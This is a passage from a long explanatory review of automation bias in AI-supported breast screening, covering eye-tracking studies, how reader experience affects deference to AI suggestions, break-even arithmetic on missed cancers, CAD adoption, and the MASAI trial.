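The eyes move across an image in jumps separated by pauses, called fixations, when people take in most of the detail. For cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it (p = 0.03), a fall of about 6%. Over a 30-second reading, that is about 13 fixations instead of 14.

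The other change was on the healthy mammograms with false marks, where fixations lasted 0.56 seconds without AI and 0.54 seconds with it (p < 0.01). AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues report them for the false positives, both in their abstract and in a passage quoted in Hall's article *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), which misprints the durations as 54 and 56 seconds.

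Both fixation rates are oddly low, since people looking at a picture usually make about three fixations per second. Taib and colleagues probably counted only longer fixations, or only those in certain parts of the image. AuntMinnie's description of the measurement, "maintained gaze over specific image areas", fits either possibility. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing the two rounds than for describing all of the readers' eye movements.

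The statistical evidence is also weaker for the gaze changes than for the decisions. AuntMinnie reports a p-value of 0.001 for the shorter fixations, which is lower than a Wilcoxon test on ten readers can produce. The gaze comparisons must have used a larger sample, perhaps the 140 separate readings of each type of mammogram. If the analysis treated readings by the same person as independent, the p-values are too small. Two measures and four types of mammogram also allow eight comparisons, and a p-value of 0.03 is not remarkable among that many.

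Taib and colleagues found that correct AI output did not alter the readers' fixations, which supports a real effect of the AI's errors. If the readers had looked less in the second round only because they had seen the images before, the same change should have appeared on the 26 correctly marked cancers. But a change that is significant for one group of images and not for another does not prove that the two groups differ, especially when the change is this small.

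### Did readers fail to look, or look and dismiss?

The City University London group had suggested that a missing prompt might either cut the reader's search short or lead the reader to dismiss a sign already found. Taib and colleagues favour the first explanation. In Hall's article they attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Pesapane goes further, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism", because readers fixated less often and for less time on the mammograms with cancer. The claim about time repeats the mistake about the shorter fixations, which occurred on the healthy women's mammograms.

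The change in fixations looks much too small to explain the loss of cancers. Suppose that every fixation has the same independent chance of leading the reader to the cancer. If *n* is the number of fixations and *p* is that chance, then:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If search were random, a reader who finds 71% of the cancers would still find about 69% with 6% fewer fixations. Sensitivity would fall to 39% only with about 60% fewer. Real searches are not random, but no plausible version of this calculation explains the loss of nearly half the detected cancers by so small a drop in fixations, unless the lost fixations were the very ones needed to find those cancers.

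That exception is important because an average over the whole image can stay almost constant while the reader looks at different places. If the AI marked a harmless area in one breast, a reader might spend several fixations there and never look at the cancer in the other. Fixations per second are also a poor measure of stopping early, because a reader who searches at the usual pace and stops after 15 seconds has the same rate as one who continues for 30.

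Reading times are more relevant to early stopping. With AI, the median time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms without prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Readers may have stopped sooner when they saw no prompts, but checking prompts also takes time. Mammograms with many prompts also probably look more complicated, and might have taken longer even without AI.

The shorter fixations on the healthy women are no easier to interpret. Taib and colleagues read them as a sign of "quicker, more superficial review". *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty* (Jiang, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation. In that study, 20 readers interpreted 60 mammograms, and their fixations were shortest on mammograms that were easy for both radiologists and an AI model, and longest on those that were difficult for both. Fixations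 were shorter on mammograms that were difficult only for the AI than on those that were difficult only for the radiologists. So fixations seem to get shorter when a person finds the decision easier. The Nottingham readers made better decisions about the healthy women with AI, and perhaps a low score had settled their doubts.

Readers often make both kinds of miss without any software. *Effects of lesion conspicuity on visual search in mammogram reading* describes an experiment in which 66% of the malignant masses attracted some visual attention from unaided readers, who reported 71% of those. They therefore never looked at about 34% of the masses and looked at another 19% without reporting them. On the same women's previous mammograms, where the cancers had gone unreported in the clinic, the figures were 43% and 34%. So when a reader using AI misses a cancer without looking at it, the AI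 did not necessarily cause the miss. A long look also does not mean that the reader will recall the woman. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students’ self-monitoring and learning* reports that radiologists look longer at places where they miss an abnormality than at places where they detect one.

On balance, the Nottingham results fit dismissal better than a failure to look, because readers' decisions changed a great deal while their fixations hardly changed. Readers also became less willing to recall healthy women whose mammograms had marks on them, even though a mark draws attention to an area. They had probably looked at many of the marked areas and judged them harmless. The simplest explanation is that they also looked at many of the missed cancers, which the AI had not flagged, and judged those harmless too.

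However, this is an inference from averages. The decisive evidence would be the gaze recordings for each cancer that a reader found without AI but missed with it. If the reader's eyes never came near the cancer when reading with AI, the search failed. If they rested on it for a second or more, the reader most likely saw the sign and dismissed it.

### Dutch radiologists who searched less and did better

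A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands had shown that AI can narrow a reader's search without overall harm. Their study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions, who had a median of 12 years' experience. The radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without Transpara, software that gave each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100.

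| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until the first fixation on the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

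The radiologists were better at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without when they used AI. They also recalled 50 more of the 900 readings of mammograms with cancer, although this increase fell just short of statistical significance. Gommers and colleagues measured how much of the breast lay within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a fixation, and this area was about 14% smaller with AI. The radiologists used the time they saved to look at the suspicious areas.

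This relative change in coverage is more than twice as large as the change in fixation rate in Nottingham, yet detection improved. Looking at less of the image helps when the AI has marked the right places but is a risk when the cancer lies elsewhere, and Gommers and colleagues averaged their results over a set in which the AI performed very well. In the group's later experiment, which included many of the software's errors, the radiologists' judgement became worse on the mammograms that the AI had classed wrongly.

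The radiologists usually looked at a cancer within four seconds, and no sooner with AI than without it. This may be because they had to switch the AI's marks on, since a figure caption in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) compares coverage before and after they did so. If they looked at the cancer before they saw any mark, the AI must have helped them mainly to judge what they had already noticed. A missing mark could then do harm by making a sign the reader has already seen look less serious.

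In the same press release, Gommers suggests that low scores reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores made them take a second, more careful look. This reassurance is useful when the woman is healthy, but a reader with this habit will move on just as quickly when the AI gives a low score to a cancer.

Gommers and colleagues also divided the cancers that the radiologists missed into search errors (the reader never looked at the cancer), recognition errors (looked only briefly) and decision errors (looked for longer but still did not recall the woman). *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports unchanged error rates, which would mean that the AI did not make any of these kinds of miss more common. But that article also reports unchanged visual coverage, contrary to the abstract, so it is not a strong source.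 The classification also covers every missed cancer, whether or not the AI had marked it, so it cannot show what happened to the unmarked cancers.

Other experiments confirm that how much of an image people look at and how many abnormalities they miss can change separately. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) asked 52 untrained people to search 100 artificial images for clusters of calcifications, and tracked the eyes of 48 of them. The Manchester participants looked at less of the image when they knew that prompts would follow, but they found about as many of the unmarked clusters as they did without CAD (p = 0.38). By contrast, in a small study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who saw marks from the start covered more of the lungs, found the abnormality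 sooner and looked at it for longer.

### How far the Nottingham results extend

All ten readers read without AI first, as in Stockholm, so the AI was not the only difference between the two rounds. By the second round, they may have remembered some images or grown tired of recalling so many women. Soh and colleagues found no change when expert readers repeated a test under identical conditions, so repetition alone is unlikely to have lowered sensitivity by 32 points. Repetition could more easily explain the 6% change in fixations or the 0.02-second change in their length.

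The readers knew mammography well but had little experience of reading with AI, a limit that Taib and colleagues acknowledge. With more practice, readers might learn which cancers the system tends to miss, but they might also trust it more, because its errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in the study's set of cases. The experiment tested only one company's product, and other systems differ in how many marks they show and whether they display a score.

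Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should give priority to reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false positives, but without increasing the number of prompts, because readings with more prompts took longer. It is hard to do both without better software. Lowering the cut-off for display would mark more cancers, but also more healthy tissue. It might not even help with the cancers, because the new marks would have scores below 10, and readers who felt reassured by a score of 35 would probably not worry about one that low.

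Readers' ability to dismiss false positives is also easy to overstate. With AI, they recalled about 61% of the healthy women whose mammograms had false marks. That was better than their unaided reading of the same difficult images, but the rate is too high to support Hall's conclusion that they handled wrong marks well and maintained good specificity.

Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, wrote one of two editorials published with the full paper in *Radiology* in July 2026. She warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a system performing well might not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine changes the system's accuracy. The Nottingham readers had hardly used AI, and the system was wrong on nearly half the mammograms, so long familiarity cannot explain the result there. The danger Clauser describes would therefore add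 to the one that Taib and colleagues measured. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms representative of its own patients. She also asked for research into how automation bias arises, and for particular care with residents who learn to read with AI.

Jeremy Wolfe, whose experiments on rare targets appear earlier, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the Dutch study. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes his editorial, in which he points out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists who used it, so they could have trusted it more. He noted that, with a suitable cut-off, the AI could have cleared half of the healthy women in that set without missing any cancers. Readers in both studies had no way to tell from the screen how reliable their system was. The Dutch radiologists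 lost accuracy by overruling one that was nearly always right, while the Nottingham readers missed cancers by accepting the lack of a prompt from one that was often wrong.

Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, argued in the second editorial on the Nottingham study that researchers should evaluate the whole diagnostic system, not only the algorithm. Strigini and colleagues had proposed the same for CAD in 2003. The local tests that Clauser recommends would reveal a drop in the AI's accuracy, but a clinic would also have to test its readers to learn how many of the AI's misses they would catch.

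## Which readers were misled most, and why

The Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years' experience, yet with AI they recalled far fewer of the women whose cancers it had missed. In Cologne, by contrast, newcomers to mammography had the largest drop. The table compares these results with those of the other experiments on experience or skill.

| Experiment | How the readers differed | Less experienced or weaker readers | More experienced or stronger readers |
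| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues, Cologne | About 5 or 130 months of reading mammograms | 59.9 points less accurate with wrong than with correct suggestions | 36.8 points less accurate |
| Pesapane and colleagues, Milan | Low or high experience, two readers each | Followed 41.7% of wrong suggestions | Followed 30.0% |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, online | Mammograms read per week, and how recently | No significant difference | No significant difference |
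| Povyakalo and colleagues, UK trial | Measured skill | Gained 1.6 points of sensitivity on easy cancers | Lost 14.5 points on hard cancers |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, Stockholm | Over 5 or over 10 years in breast imaging | Withdrew 25% of flags | Withdrew 21% |
| Taib and colleagues, Nottingham | One group, median 14 years | Not tested | Lost 32 points of sensitivity on cancers the AI missed |

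The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The Cologne drop includes the help readers got from correct suggestions, whereas the Nottingham figure compares reading with and without AI. Taib and colleagues also didn't test newcomers, so their study doesn't show whether newcomers would have lost more or less.

The gap between the least and most experienced radiologists in Milan is small. The percentages in AuntMinnieEurope mean that the two least experienced radiologists followed 25 of 60 wrong suggestions and the two most experienced followed 18 of 60. The less experienced pair abandoned correct first readings 23 times, and the more experienced pair did so 17 times. Even if all the decisions were independent, a gap of 25 to 18 would arise by chance almost one time in five. One unusually trusting reader could also produce it, since each group had only two people.

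For Stockholm, the table lists the second reader as the less experienced, although the paper is inconsistent about this. Either way, the AI did not clearly mislead this reader more. The second reader changed decisions more often but was right in 69% of withdrawals, compared with 62% for the first readers, and mistaken withdrawals made up about 8% of flagged readings for both.

### Years, workload, skill and familiarity with AI

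Years in practice, yearly workload, measured skill and familiarity with AI do not necessarily go together. A radiologist with 15 years in practice may rarely read mammograms. British screening readers must interpret at least 5,000 a year, according to *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, but most of the radiologists in the online test read fewer than about 500.

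A heavy workload did not protect the Nottingham readers, who all worked in the British programme. In the online test, radiologists at every level of workload followed suggestions that were too low. Those who read fewer than five mammograms a week and those who read more than 50 had the highest proportions of correct ratings that overruled a wrong suggestion. Recent practice may prevent large errors, since only radiologists who had read no mammograms for six months rated a breast three categories too high. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues seem to have compared groups by average error, an insensitive measure, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

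Familiarity with AI is the hardest of the four to assess. The online test compared radiologists who had used AI software with those who had not, using the same measure, and again found no difference. The Nottingham readers had hardly used AI, so their results cannot show whether practice with it helps.

*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of experience in the same readers. In Florence, 26 radiologists, four of them residents, read 150 mammograms, 30 with cancer, first without AI and then, at least 15 days later, with Lunit's output on the screen. The group sizes for yearly workloads below 3,000 are inferred from the published averages.

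| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 6 years in breast imaging (13) | 65.4% | 82.1% | 16.7 |
| 6 to 10 years (3) | 82.2% | 87.8% | 5.6 |
| Over 10 years (10) | 70.3% | 86.7% | 16.4 |
| Under 1,000 mammograms a year (about 5) | 50.0% | 75.3% | 25.3 |
| 1,000 to 3,000 a year (about 3) | 74.4% | 85.6% | 11.2 |
| Over 3,000 a year (18) | 73.7% | 86.9% | 13.2 |
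| Self-rated beginner (9) | 60.7% | 79.6% | 18.9 |
| Self-rated average (9) | 68.9% | 85.2% | 16.3 |
| Self-rated expert (8) | 79.2% | 89.2% | 10.0 |
| Lower half by unaided sensitivity (13) | 56.7% | 79.7% | 23.0 |
| Upper half by unaided sensitivity (13) | 81.8% | 89.2% | 7.4 |

Years of experience were a poor guide to skill. Working unaided, radiologists with more than ten years in breast imaging found only about five percentage points more of the cancers than those with fewer than six. Workload mattered more, but mainly for the roughly five radiologists who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year. Radiologists' ratings of their own expertise matched their sensitivity fairly well. An experiment that divides readers only by years of experience may therefore put strong and weak readers in the same group.

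### Who gains most from correct output

Every group in Florence found more cancers with AI, and average specificity rose from 90.8% to 91.8%. Lunit's system had found 25 of the 30 cancers, so its output usually helped. The published averages combine those 25 cancers with the five it missed, so they show the benefit minus any harm.

The weaker half of the readers gained three times as many percentage points as the stronger half, largely because they had more misses to correct. Without AI, the weaker half missed 43.3% of the cancers, and they gained 23.0 points with it, equal to about half of those misses. The stronger half missed only 18.2% and recovered about two-fifths of those. As a share of their misses, the two halves' gains were therefore more similar than the raw gains suggest.

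Regression to the mean also exaggerates the difference, because Brancato and colleagues divided the radiologists by their unaided results. If each radiologist's score varied by chance as much as a score based on 30 independent decisions would, regression could explain up to about seven points of the 15.6-point difference between the two groups' gains. It cannot explain the large gain among those who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year, because that group was defined by workload. Practice may have contributed to every gain in the table, because all the radiologists read without AI first.

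In the Munich experiment on brain aneurysms, false marks misled the three inexperienced readers most, but AI also helped them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with AI. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that change could be due to chance. The moderately and very experienced readers already found at least 94% of the aneurysms, so they had little to gain. The researchers chose the scans to include false alarms, so the experiment is not a good test of what happens when AI misses an aneurysm.

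Older software helped newcomers much less, as the residents' five-point gain with CAD in the 2014 comparison suggests.

### Why newcomers followed more wrong suggestions

A recent experiment makes the difference found in Cologne more credible. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 written breast cases invented by a chatbot. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

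Each case came with a supposed AI estimate of cancer risk. Some residents saw a correct estimate and others saw a wrong one for the same case. Case difficulty therefore cannot explain the difference in results between correct and wrong advice, though it might in the Cologne study.

The junior residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. The senior residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3%. For the cancers alone, the juniors' accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25) to 48% (12 of 25). The residents worked from descriptions rather than images, so they did not have to find anything. The wrong estimates also differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points, which probably made them easier for a knowledgeable resident to reject than a BI-RADS suggestion that is off by one category.

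The Cologne researchers suggested that inexperienced readers were misled more because they doubted their own ratings, according to Diagnostic Imaging. But these readers were also less skilled, so comparing the groups cannot show that doubt was the cause. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers some support for the explanation. When residents changed how confident they felt but kept the same category, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

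The Munich results fit this explanation less well, because most of the ratings that rose after a false mark were for arteries that the same reader had confidently called clear without AI. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether an inexperienced reader follows more wrong suggestions on the mammograms they feel least sure about.

A radiologist who has seen hundreds of harmless cysts can compare a suspicious rating with those cases, but a newcomer has few remembered cases to use. Conti and colleagues note that radiologists may overlook diagnoses linked to signs they have never seen. Radiologists may also give too much weight to striking cases they remember and forget how rare a disease is. Conti and colleagues class much of the evidence on such biases in breast imaging as theoretical.

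The Turkish residents provide better evidence that knowledge matters, although that knowledge need not come from remembered cases. They rated their trust in each estimate from 1 to 5. The seniors' median rating was 5 when the estimate was correct and 1 when it was wrong, while the juniors' medians were 4 and 3. The seniors could evidently tell when an estimate did not fit the findings, and the juniors were much less able to. It is unclear from the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues whether the seniors learnt this from patients or from teaching, because they had had more of both.

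Every group in Cologne began with the same ten correct suggestions, so this start can explain why newcomers followed more wrong ones only if it affected newcomers more. It may have, because an expert who disagrees with a correct suggestion may count it against the system, whereas a newcomer may assume that the mistake was their own. The Munich experiment also began with five correct examples, and only the inexperienced readers then became significantly more suspicious of false marks. Neither experiment had a group that began with a mix of correct and wrong examples, so the effect of starting with only correct ones remains unknown.

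The Cologne groups differed most clearly when the suggested rating was too high. Cautious newcomers may accept such suggestions readily because an unnecessary test seems a smaller mistake than a missed cancer. In Munich, readers agreed that missing an aneurysm was worse than a false alarm. Two radiologists said that fear of legal consequences would compel them to follow up an AI finding they doubted. The inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with false AI marks on the screen, compared with nine times without AI.

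However, caution cannot explain why inexperienced readers also accept false reassurance. The junior Turkish residents' accuracy fell by 44 points on cancers when the estimate was too low, and by 28 points on benign cases when it was too high. The radiologists in the online test also followed low suggestions more often than high ones. A lack of knowledge, perhaps combined with low confidence, explains errors in both directions better than a fear of missing cancer does.

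### Easier to sway or more to lose

Readers who often give way to wrong advice do not always lose the most by it. Wrong advice can do this kind of harm only when the reader would have been right alone, so for a decision with two options:

loss = chance of being right unaided × chance of switching when advised wrongly

The first two rows of the next table are invented examples of the formula. The Cologne row uses the earlier estimates of unaided accuracy and switching. Those estimates depend on the same assumptions as the formula, so they do not test it. The Nottingham row treats the fall in sensitivity on cancers the AI missed as correct decisions that readers gave up.

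| Readers | Right unaided | Switched when advised wrongly | Loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented weaker reader | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| Invented stronger reader | 90% | 40% | 36 |
| Cologne newcomers (estimate) | 49% | 60% | 30 |
| Nottingham readers | 71% | 45% | 32 |

The stronger hypothetical reader resists more of the wrong advice but still loses more correct answers, because that reader had more to lose. The Cologne newcomers and the Nottingham experts may likewise have lost similar amounts for different reasons. The similar totals are partly coincidence, since one group chose BI-RADS categories and the other decided on recalls. But the formula shows that newcomers can be easier to sway even when experts lose at least as many correct answers.

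A reader's chance of being right also depends on how hard the cancer is to detect. Povyakalo and colleagues estimated the chance of recall for cancers that CAD had not correctly marked. For a cancer that 62% of readers missed, they estimated a skilled reader's chance at 47% without CAD and 31% with it. For a cancer that 92% missed, they estimated a slightly less skilled reader's chance at 7% without CAD and 3% with it. The second reader would lose more than half of the correct decisions, but the drop is only four percentage points because that reader would rarely have recalled the patient even without CAD.

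The formula explains less of the UK result for the six strongest readers. Without CAD, they recalled 40.4% of the hard cancers, while the other 44 readers recalled 29.3%. If both groups had lost correct decisions at the same rate, the strongest readers would have lost only about 1.4 times as many percentage points as the others. But they lost a net 13 of their 36 correct decisions, while the trial's overall gain of 18 recalls implies that the others lost at most about 22 of their 193.

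The strongest readers therefore also seem to have been easier to sway, the opposite of the pattern in Cologne. Luck in selecting the six probably explains part of this. The weaker readers also missed more hard cancers that a correct prompt could help them find, and gains on these cancers would have hidden some of their losses.

Skill protects readers if it lets them recognise bad advice. The senior Turkish residents answered about 90% of cases correctly, so they had many correct answers that bad advice could have changed, but they hardly ever changed their answers when the estimate was wrong.

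### When it is reasonable to defer

Giving way to a better adviser is not always a failure of judgement. Let *a* be the chance that the reader is right alone, *p* the chance that the AI system is right, and *s* the chance that the reader gives way when they disagree. For a decision with two options, if the reader's errors are unrelated to the system's:

change in accuracy = *s* × *p* × (1 − *a*) − *s* × (1 − *p*) × *a* = *s* × (*p* − *a*)

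Following the system can help a newcomer and harm an expert, because readers gain when the system is more accurate than they are and lose when it is less accurate. With a system that is right 70% of the time, as in the main part of the Cologne experiment, the hypothetical weaker reader gains 12 points overall and the stronger one loses 8. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the weaker reader gains 27 points and the stronger one gains 2.

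In screening, the system's accuracy has to be compared with the reader's separately for women with and without cancer, because cancer is so rare that software which cleared everyone would be correct for about 99.5% of women and miss every cancer. A system may also be better than the reader on average but worse at one type of sign, and the reader should not defer to it when that sign is present.

The radiologists in the online test would have scored higher by always deferring to the AI. The weaker half of the radiologists in Florence also did worse with AI than the AI did alone, with a sensitivity of 79.7% compared with 83.3%, so they must have dismissed some cancers that it had marked. The stronger half reached 89.2% with AI, higher than either the AI alone or their own unaided reading.

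But even the weaker radiologists could find cancers that the AI missed. Brancato and colleagues simulated double reading by combining each radiologist's unaided decisions with the AI's and recalling a woman if either flagged her. With the weaker half, sensitivity rose to 89.5%, which means these radiologists had found, on average, about two of the five cancers the AI missed. That is more than expected by chance, since radiologists reading alone wrongly flagged only about 9% of the breasts without cancer. This rule also caused more false alarms, lowering average specificity across all the radiologists to 83.0%.

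In Florence, an inexperienced reader who accepted every AI result would have found more cancers than by reading alone, but would have missed the same five cancers as the AI. In double reading, that reader would therefore contribute nothing beyond the AI's result.

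## Whether wrong prompts cost cancers in routine screening

About one in 200 women screened has cancer. If software misses a fifth of these cancers, a reader meets a miss about once in every 1,000 mammograms, whereas the Nottingham readers met 14 in a set of 60. Their loss of 32 percentage points may accurately describe how readers respond to an AI's misses, but a screening programme could still lose few cancers this way. The number lost also depends on how often the software misses a cancer and how many extra cancers readers find when it is right.

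### How far the experiments are from screening

The table compares the main experiments with ordinary screening. Its last row uses figures from *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, which compared radiologists' screening results with those of AI software working alone at a 10% cut-off.

| Setting | Mammograms with cancer | Wrong output | Answer affected a patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
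| City University London, Study 1 | 50% | Missed 67% of cancers | No |
| UK trial of CAD | 33% | Missed 25% of cancers | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | 71% (any abnormality) | Missed 10% or 50% of abnormalities | No |
| Kunar, timing of prompts | 10% | Missed 40% of cancers, marked 25% of healthy images | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues, Cologne | unclear | 30% of suggestions | No |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, online | unclear | 27% of suggestions | No |
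| Pesapane and colleagues, Milan | 50% | At least 30% of suggestions | No |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, Stockholm | 50% | Missed 31% of cancers, flagged 4% of healthy women | No |
| Gommers and colleagues, Dutch timing experiment | 50% | Missed 12% of cancers, marked 52% of healthy women | No |
| Taib and colleagues, Nottingham | 67% | Missed 35% of cancers, marked 70% of healthy women | No |
| Ordinary screening | about 0.16% | Missed 33% of cancers, flagged 7% of healthy women | Yes |

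In several experiments, the software did no worse per cancer than the AI in the last row. Cancer prevalence differed much more and was at least 60 times as high in the experiments.

The miss rate of current systems depends on the cut-off and on which cancers researchers count. The rate was 14% in the series of invasive cancers that Hall described in 2025, less than half the figure in the last row. The radiologists in the last row's study missed 30%, and some of the cancers that they and the AI missed were probably invisible on the mammogram.

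Readers tend to miss more cancers when cancer is as rare as it is in screening, and using software to sort the mammograms would raise the prevalence only slightly. Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the prevalence in North American screening at about 0.4%. He notes that if software removed half of the mammograms as normal, prevalence among the rest would rise only to 0.8%.

### How much readers must gain to break even

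Let *f* be the share of cancers that the software misses, *L* the sensitivity that readers lose on those cancers, and *G* the sensitivity that they gain on the rest. Then:

change in overall sensitivity = (1 − *f*) × *G* − *f* × *L*

Readers break even when the two terms are equal, so the smallest gain that makes up for the loss is:

*G* = *f* × *L* ÷ (1 − *f*)

Suppose that software misses 20 of 100 cancers and that readers' sensitivity on those 20 falls by 32 percentage points, as in Nottingham. Readers then miss 6.4 cancers that they would have found without the software. To offset this, they must find 6.4 more among the other 80, a gain of 8 points. These inputs are illustrative, since the 20% is a round number and the 32 points come from one small test set. The next table shows how much the required gain depends on them. Its smaller loss, 15 points, matches the fall in the Dutch timing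 experiment, though that fall was not statistically significant.

| Cancers the software misses | Gain needed if readers lose 15 points | Gain needed if readers lose 32 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 3.8 points | 8.0 points |
| 33% | 7.4 points | 15.8 points |

The bottom right figure is probably too pessimistic, because *f* and *L* have to describe the same cancers. A miss rate of 33% in screening includes cancers that nobody could see, and the AI cannot cause readers to miss those. The Nottingham readers found 71% of the AI's misses unaided. If readers in a clinic would find only 40% of them, a loss of 32 points would mean missing four in every five of the cancers they would have found unaided.

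Readers also have limited room to improve. In the UK trial, they could have gained at most 14 percentage points on the cancers that CAD marked correctly, and they gained 1.6. They lost about two points on the quarter of cancers that CAD missed, but a gain of only 0.7 on the marked cancers would have offset that. CAD therefore had a net benefit, though it was close to zero when averaged over all cancers. A reader who would find 95% of the marked cancers without CAD can gain at most 5 points, so they could not gain 8.

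The formula also gives every cancer equal weight. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and some cases would never have harmed the woman. If readers with software find one more DCIS but miss one more invasive cancer, the formula gives no net change, although the women as a group are probably worse off.

### What happened when clinics adopted CAD

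American clinics adopted CAD quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for the technology in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

An American comparison published in 2007 covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced the ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, radiologists' specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be chance because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD. Radiologists found 12% fewer invasive cancers and 34% more DCIS per 1,000 mammograms, though neither change was statistically significant.

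These radiologists recalled more women with CAD, whereas the readers in Study 1 and in Nottingham recalled fewer. False marks probably caused the increase, since a missing mark gives no reason to recall anyone. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a similar but smaller change. Specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% at centres that adopted CAD, and sensitivity did not change.

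Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 digital mammography examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost identical. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way, of which 1.2 were DCIS with CAD and 0.9 without.

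The more troubling result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Their specificity was about one percentage point higher with CAD. A higher recall threshold would explain only about one of the 6.3 percentage points of lost sensitivity, under the bell-curve assumption used for the earlier studies.

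Missing prompts could explain a 6.3-point loss in readers' overall sensitivity only if CAD missed a fairly large share of cancers. If CAD had no effect on the cancers it marked, the whole loss must come from those it missed. With a miss rate of 25%, as in the UK trial, readers' sensitivity for the missed cancers would have to fall by 25 points. With a miss rate of 10%, as in earlier evaluations of the ImageChecker, it would have to fall by 63 points, which is hard to believe.

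Other explanations are at least as good. The study was not randomized, and the radiologists used CAD at some of their workplaces and not at others, so the women, equipment and working conditions may have differed. They read only 45,990 examinations without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate, and the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. The result worried Lehman and colleagues, who mentioned unmarked cancers as a possible reason but advised caution because the result came from a subgroup.

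In Britain, Gilbert and colleagues tested whether CAD could replace a second reader. In the trial reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), 28 of every 30 women had their mammograms read both by two readers and by one reader with CAD. Of 227 cancers, the pairs found 199 and the single readers with CAD found 198. The single readers recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for the pairs.

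That result supports using CAD in place of a second reader, but the effect of CAD's misses remains unknown because the trial had no group in which one reader worked without it. The total of 198 would fit if CAD's misses caused no reader errors. It would also fit if single readers overlooked some cancers because CAD hadn't marked them, but found more of the cancers it had marked.

### Cancer detection with deep-learning systems

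The strongest evidence on current software comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial in which AI scores determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 randomly assigned women.

| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
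| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier analyses of the trial found 29% more cancers at screening and 44% less reading work, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

Interval cancers are the best measure of harm, because a cancer that readers dismiss may be diagnosed before the woman's next screening appointment. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just within the 20% increase that the trial's designers had decided in advance to accept. A large overall harm is therefore unlikely, but the result is compatible with anything from a modest increase in interval cancers to a substantial reduction.

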